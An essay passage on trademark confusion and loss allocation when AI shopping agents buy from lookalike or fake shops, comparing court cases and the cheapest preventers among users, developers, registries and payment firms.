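Trademark infringement usually depends on whether customers are likely to be confused about who made or sold something. In *Multi Time Machine v. Amazon* (2015), shoppers searched Amazon for a brand of watch it didn't sell, and Amazon showed them similar watches from other brands. According to Justia's summary, an American appeals court found the labels and photographs so clear that no reasonably prudent online shopper would be likely to be confused. A dissenting judge thought a jury should decide whether the results had attracted shoppers through initial confusion, even if they understood the difference before buying. De Amstalden and Schafer's *When Brand Distinctiveness is in the AI of the Beholder* compares this with a case that the cosmetics company Lush brought against Amazon,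 in which a British court reached the opposite result on very similar facts.

Those courts disagreed about human shoppers, and agents will make the question harder. IPWatchdog's *AI Chatbots and Trademark Confusion* (2026) argues that a trademark case requires confusion, and that there is no confusion when no human does the choosing. On this view, trademark law protects people's beliefs, and nobody held a false belief when the agent picked the wrong shoes.

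Managing IP's *Agentic AI* suggests that the relevant consumer is probably the person who wrote the prompt. Someone who asks for Converse and receives a lookalike may be confused when the box arrives. In *Iconix*, the UK Supreme Court accepted that confusion after a sale can count toward infringement. The American statute also leaves room for this argument, because it prohibits uses likely to cause confusion, mistake or deception without requiring that the confused person be a purchaser. Pane (2025) would instead adapt the law's idea of the average consumer to purchases that AI makes or heavily influences.

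The second view seems stronger when the user named a brand, since the agent was carrying out that person's choice, than when the user asked for any good running shoe. The question hardly matters for most of the cloned shops found so far, because people can also see those sites and be confused by them. It would matter much more for a fake that only agents can see. A fake database tool with an original name may not infringe a trademark on either view.

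### Who could prevent the loss most cheaply?

The party that can stop a fake most cheaply is often not the one that pays for it.

| Party | Cheap precaution | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
| User | Set a spending limit and check new sellers | Strong, but the user may never see the fake |
| Agent developer | Check the seller and ask about unfamiliar ones | Mixed, because checks slow the agent and block some genuine purchases |
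| Registry or marketplace | Remove a fake once for all users | Reputation, and legal duties for some marketplaces |
| Payment firm | Refuse or freeze the fraudster's account | Strong when the firm has to fund refunds |

Developers can make some improvements at almost no cost, such as adding the one-sentence warning that Wu and colleagues tested. They lose sales if customers find the agent annoying, but may lose nothing when a customer pays a fake shop. Making developers liable would correct that imbalance, but it could also lead them to exclude small, unfamiliar shops, which are the hardest to check.

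Registries can block impostors for everyone at once by removing fakes or reserving names that models often invent. But not all registries see this as their job, as GitHub's response to Spira and colleagues showed.

Payment firms can see many customers paying the same account, which no single user can. But according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Signed permissions such as AP2's could supply that information.

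The UK's equal split also gives the fraudster's own bank a reason to be careful about who opens an account, because that bank owes £42,500 on a claim at the £85,000 limit. A bank whose terms leave the loss with the customer has less reason to look for fake shops, even though it may be the only party that can still stop the payment.
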